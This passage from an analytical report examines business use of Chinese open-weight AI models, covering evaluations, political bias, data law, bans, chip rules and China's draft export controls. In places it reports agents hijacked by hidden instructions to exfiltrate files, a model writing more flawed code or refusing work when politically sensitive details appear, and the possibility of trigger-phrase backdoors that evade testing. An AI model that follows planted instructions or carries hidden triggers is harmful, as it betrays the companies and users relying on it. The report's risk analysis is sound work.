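CAISI doesn't appear biased against Chinese models, however. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which raised GLM-5.2's scores; without it, they would have been 5% to 10% lower. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its own set-up. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and had called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in its November 2025 evaluation. It also published the good hijacking results, which a biased tester would have had little reason to do.

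### Political content and flawed code

Chinese developers train their models to avoid some political subjects or follow the official line on them. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. This matters most to companies whose products answer questions about news, history or politics, and less for tasks such as sorting invoices, where these subjects rarely come up.

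The bias varies widely among Chinese models, and further training can reduce it, as Thomson Reuters found with Qwen. In the company's test of political neutrality, the unmodified GLM-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8. One company's test can't establish that GLM-5.2 is more neutral, because the result depends on which questions the testers chose and what they counted as neutral.

Political details in a prompt can also affect how a model handles unrelated tasks. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment in which researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 ordinary programming tasks and added irrelevant political details. Without those details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when the prompt stated that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual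 movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the program in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it.

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so the effect did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. It suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain subjects might have made its work worse whenever those subjects appeared, but did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned the flaws.

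The experiment is a warning for a human rights group or a company with customers in Tibet. For most others, the 19% matters more, because it applies to every program R1 writes. Companies have to check code from any model for flaws, whether or not the model is Chinese. R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may behave differently, but a company could repeat the experiment on its own tasks in a few days. It would find only the triggers it thought to test, though. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave after one particular phrase, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase.

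### What self-hosting changes

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security, since a developer can add filters or change the model. Its findings therefore cover the risks that remain when a company hosts the model itself.

| Risk | Developer's servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can read requests and files | Yes | No |
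| The developer can change or withdraw the model | Yes | No |
| Political bias from training | Yes | Yes, unless further training removes it |
| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes flawed code | Yes | Yes |
| Users can remove the safeguards | Difficult | Easy |
| Securing the machines | The developer's job | The company's job |

The risk in the first row worries most security departments because Chinese law can require companies in China to hand over data. Self-hosting removes this risk as long as the company using the model also controls what the model can reach. A hijacked agent with internet access can still send files to an attacker, wherever the model runs and even if the attacker has no connection with the developer.

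A Western cloud provider also keeps requests away from the developer, but quality can vary by provider. In August, Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each hosting service preserves. A provider can save money by storing the parameters less precisely, for example, so a company that has tested a model on one service can't assume the same results on another.

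Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the safeguards. Z.ai acknowledges that it can't control how people change or use GLM-5.3 after it releases the weights. This is partly an advantage for companies that use the model, since their security teams can remove refusals that get in the way of legitimate work. But those companies also have to add their own controls for employees and customers.

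Self-hosted models don't update automatically. If Z.ai releases a version that is harder to hijack, a company running GLM-5.2 stays exposed until it downloads, tests and deploys the new version.

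## Laws, procurement rules and chip supply

Governments have mostly banned Chinese AI models from their own offices and left private companies free to use them. As of early December 2026, no general ban on companies' use of these models appears to be in force in the United States, the European Union, Australia, Japan or South Korea. The supply of new models is less secure, because an American rule on rented chips could slow the Chinese developers and a draft Chinese rule could limit the weights they release.

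### Bans on government use

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Most older rules date from the weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

| Who issued the rule | Date | What it covers | Who must obey |
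|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | October 2026 | DeepSeek technology on IT systems | Federal civilian agencies |
| US Congress, in the annual defence law | December 2025 | AI from DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | January and February 2025 | DeepSeek's app on government devices | State employees |
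| Italy's data protection authority | January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | DeepSeek |
| Czech government | July 2025 | DeepSeek's app, website and API | State bodies |
| Australia's Department of Home Affairs | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Federal agencies |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | January 2025 | DeepSeek's AI service | Agencies and operators of critical infrastructure |
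| South Korea's privacy regulator | February to April 2025 | New downloads of DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek |

Every rule in the table targets DeepSeek, and most don't mention Qwen, Kimi or GLM. An organisation could therefore obey them and still have a Chinese model in its portfolio.

A ban on an app has no effect on downloaded weights. The American order is broader, since "DeepSeek technology" would ordinarily include a copy of the model on an agency's own servers. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning, however, which preceded the government's ban, exempted open DeepSeek models that run locally and do not contact the company's servers.

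In Europe, general privacy law restricts private companies more than any of these bans does. The EU's data protection regulation allows a company to send personal data to China only with safeguards that give people equivalent protection. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek's app did not meet this standard and reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content. A German insurer that sent customers' letters to DeepSeek's API would face the same objection, but it could avoid sending them to China by running the model in Frankfurt.

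Procurement rules can also affect companies that sell to governments. A software supplier that uses DeepSeek would have to remove it from any software it installs on federal systems, and it might drop the model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the federal ban to influence software firms and cloud providers in this way.

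The Pentagon's DeepSeek rule covers only a contractor's work for the Pentagon. Congress went much further against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment as an essential part of their systems, even in work unrelated to the contract. A similar rule for all Chinese models would force thousands of large companies to choose between those models and federal business, and most would presumably keep the federal business.

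### What Washington is considering

In July 2026, Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, relayed a report that the US government wanted to limit companies' use of the models. By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had considered a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. The officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

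A disclosure rule would probably deter some companies from using Chinese models, because they fear their customers' reaction. But it could also raise the measured share of enterprises using them, because companies would have to look for Chinese models inside their suppliers' products. The rule would produce the first public list of adopters, which would be better evidence for or against Gartner's forecast than any current survey.

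The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker have also not called the companies' use of Chinese models illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of their report that it reviewed. The report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. If that effort succeeded, it would reduce demand for Chinese models without banning them.

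Some members of Congress have proposed broader restrictions. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would extend the ban on federal use of DeepSeek to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make it illegal for a private company to download a Chinese model's weights. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

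The defence bill is a more likely route, since Congress passes one every year and has already used it against Huawei and DeepSeek. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

A serious incident could increase support for stricter rules, even if those rules would not have prevented it. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. A ban on companies' use of DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker, who could have downloaded the model anyway.

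### Chinese data law

Security departments worry about Chinese models partly because of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. A developer in China would find it hard to refuse such a request and might not be able to tell its customers about it.

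DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China. Encrypting the data in transit doesn't keep it private there, because the server has to decrypt a request before the model can process it. Servers in Singapore or Frankfurt offer some protection, but officials in Beijing could still pressure a parent company that controls them.

China's foreign ministry said in response to the first DeepSeek bans that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That assurance does not cover demands under the intelligence law, which would be legal in China. Defenders of Chinese suppliers can point out that the United States has comparable powers under its CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. However, an American company can challenge such a demand in an independent court, while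 a Chinese company is unlikely to succeed in opposing China's security services. Companies in other countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia, might still reasonably distrust both governments.

These laws don't give the Chinese government access to data that the developer never receives, and a company can run downloaded weights on machines with no internet connection. IANS reports that even the House committees accept that customers' data is much less likely to reach China if a company uses American servers. The committees are more concerned about how the models behave and about dependence on them, neither of which has much to do with data law.

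### The American rule on rented chips

American export controls keep the most powerful chips out of China, but Chinese developers have been able to rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's export control agency (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule applies worldwide and covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them this way. Data centres that were providing such services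 before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia B200 scores about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 330 of these chips. Thomson Reuters used up to 368 to retrain Qwen. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips to adapt a model on a slightly smaller scale, but training a new model with trillions of parameters usually takes thousands. The rule adds together data centres that work as one system, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting a large training run among them.

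The rule doesn't restrict anyone else's use of Chinese models. An American cloud provider can run GLM for a European customer on any number of chips. But the rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to serve foreign customers from rented chips, which could make their own APIs slower or more expensive and give customers another reason to use a Western host.

Moonshot seems especially exposed. It rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst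 case, since the American government could grant some licences and Moonshot could find more computing power in China. Faisal writes that Kimi K4 could be released in mid-2027.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources said the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. This suggests developers can keep improving their products while a flagship is delayed, though the comparison comes from Z.ai itself.

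Longer gaps between releases would be most noticeable just before each new model comes out. Suppose a Chinese model is six months behind the best American one at release, and American developers keep improving at the same pace. Just before the next release, the lag would be 12 months if new models come out every six months, or 18 months if they come out every year. The longer lag would matter most in difficult programming and much less in routine work.

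Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap by 2027. According to Gartner figures reported by China Daily, China met 45% of its own demand for consumer electronics chips in 2025. Gartner expects this share to reach 75% by 2030, and 51% for the semiconductor market as a whole. Phone and television chips can't replace those designed to train large models, so even the 75% figure is a poor measure of Moonshot's supply. The 51% figure is more relevant, but it covers all kinds of chips and is for 2030, three years after the deadline for Gartner's forecast about models.

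### The dispute over American models' answers

American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The developer often collects these answers by sending the other model tens of thousands of questions. This can transfer some of that model's skill at a small part of the cost of developing it. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling a model without permission.

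In April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, MeriTalk reports. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers. Proxies hide where a request comes from, which could let developers in China use OpenAI and Anthropic models even though neither company sells access there.

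In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model could have acquired some of their knowledge indirectly. This is plausible, since the web contains a lot of such text, but it only answers the accusation about the models in that paper and doesn't explain the proxy accounts that the committees describe.

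One of The Business Times' sources said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. If so, Z.ai had been relying at least partly on American models' answers. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The effect on companies that use Chinese models would depend largely on the type of penalty. If the government froze a developer's American assets and banned dealings with it, customers would have to stop paying for its API, and businesses with a paid licence for its weights could face legal problems. The position of companies that had downloaded the weights for free would be less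 clear.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The listing doesn't prohibit Americans from running GLM, but engineers could need a licence to send unpublished technical data to Z.ai's API, which is one more reason to host the model elsewhere.

### China's own export controls

China could also stop the supply of new weights. In July 2026, officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also demanded security and control in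 that speech, and argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, roughly "Announcement No. 48", 2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, how the draft would treat different ways of taking a model abroad.

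| Way of taking a model or technology abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Almost automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Almost automatic licence available |
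| Other local deployment of a restricted model abroad | Within the controls |

Beijing's draft is almost the reverse of Western security policy. It controls the transfer of the technology abroad but does not restrict the API, whereas cautious American and European companies avoid the developer's API and prefer to host the weights themselves. If both sides became stricter, a Western company's own government could block its access to the API, and China's could block its access to new weights.

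The draft doesn't go that far. The spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that licences for open-source releases would be practically immediate. The technologies China would prohibit outright include AI that writes and mutates malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. An ordinary enterprise would have little use for either.

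AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, an item on the restricted list, could matter more. Z.ai promotes GLM-5.3 for this purpose, and the strongest general models are all getting better at it. If the final technical limits covered general models with this ability, the best Chinese models might need a licence for every open release. The ministry told Ifeng that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds and that it would remove outdated technologies from the list over time. Beijing could therefore restrict exports of China's newest models while allowing exports of older ones.

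Until the final list takes effect, developers must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad, giving details such as the recipient, the country and the intended use. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

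The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final version by early December. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the models but isn't doing so. That seems right, because even if officials grant licences at once today, they can refuse them next year, and the registration system gives them a record of who is receiving the technology.

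Developers may restrict their models for commercial reasons without any order from Beijing. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large businesses that offer models as a service to sign a separate agreement. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed since early 2025. If open releases become a way to advertise better closed models, companies that insist on self-hosting will have to accept weaker ones.

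### What happens to weights that companies already have

A company that has downloaded a model no longer needs the developer, because the file contains everything the model learned and the developer can't switch it off. Alibaba released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its permissions as perpetual and irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms. If China stopped all open releases, these copies would still work, and Western hosts could still offer them.

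They would still become less useful. A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training ends, so it won't know about a new tax rule unless someone supplies the text. It also won't get the developer's improvements in programming or resistance to hijacking. The company can train the model further, as Thomson Reuters did, but at some point a newer American or European model will probably be a better starting point.

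The American government's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, shows how a ban on supply can leave existing use legal. The Commerce Department prohibited new sales and, about ten weeks later, updates, but it didn't penalise customers who kept the software. Antivirus software without updates becomes dangerous within weeks, so most customers had to replace it. A language model that sorts invoices can go without updates for much longer.

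The House chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment already in American networks. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to deal with because companies can build products on derivatives of Chinese models without disclosing where the models came from. They are right that the models are harder to find, but models are usually easier to replace because no physical equipment has to be removed. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

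### Bans that reduce the count and bans that don't

How much a ban would affect Gartner's forecast depends mostly on whether the ban covers model weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 companies use a Chinese model, ten of them only through the developer's API and 20 on their own servers or a Western cloud. A ban that covered only the API would leave those 20 companies unaffected.

| Rule | What companies do | Companies with a Chinese model |
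|---|---|---|
| No ban | Nothing changes | 30 |
| Ban on Chinese APIs | All ten API users give up Chinese models | 20 |
| Ban on Chinese APIs | Seven of the ten move to hosted weights | 27 |
| Ban on APIs that expressly permits hosted weights | Seven move, and five new companies start | 32 |
| Ban on APIs and weights | All companies comply | 0 |

The number of adopters could rise after a ban, as in the fourth row, if the rule clearly permitted companies to run the weights on American or European servers. Many security departments refuse Chinese models because they don't know what regulators will accept, and such a rule would remove some of that uncertainty.

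A ban on private companies using the weights would make the forecast much harder to meet. If the United States had a quarter of the enterprises that Gartner counts and none of them could include a Chinese model, two thirds of enterprises elsewhere would have to include one for the worldwide share to reach half. If countries with another quarter of the enterprises joined the ban, every remaining enterprise would need one.

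Such a ban looks unlikely to take full effect before the end of 2027. As recently as November, officials in Washington were reportedly looking for ways to avoid new restrictions, and companies would need time to find models hidden inside other products. A Huawei-style procurement rule is more plausible and could remove many large American companies from Gartner's count. Smaller measures could also influence companies well before they become law. Cursor's maker is already considering phasing out Chinese models, although no law requires it to.
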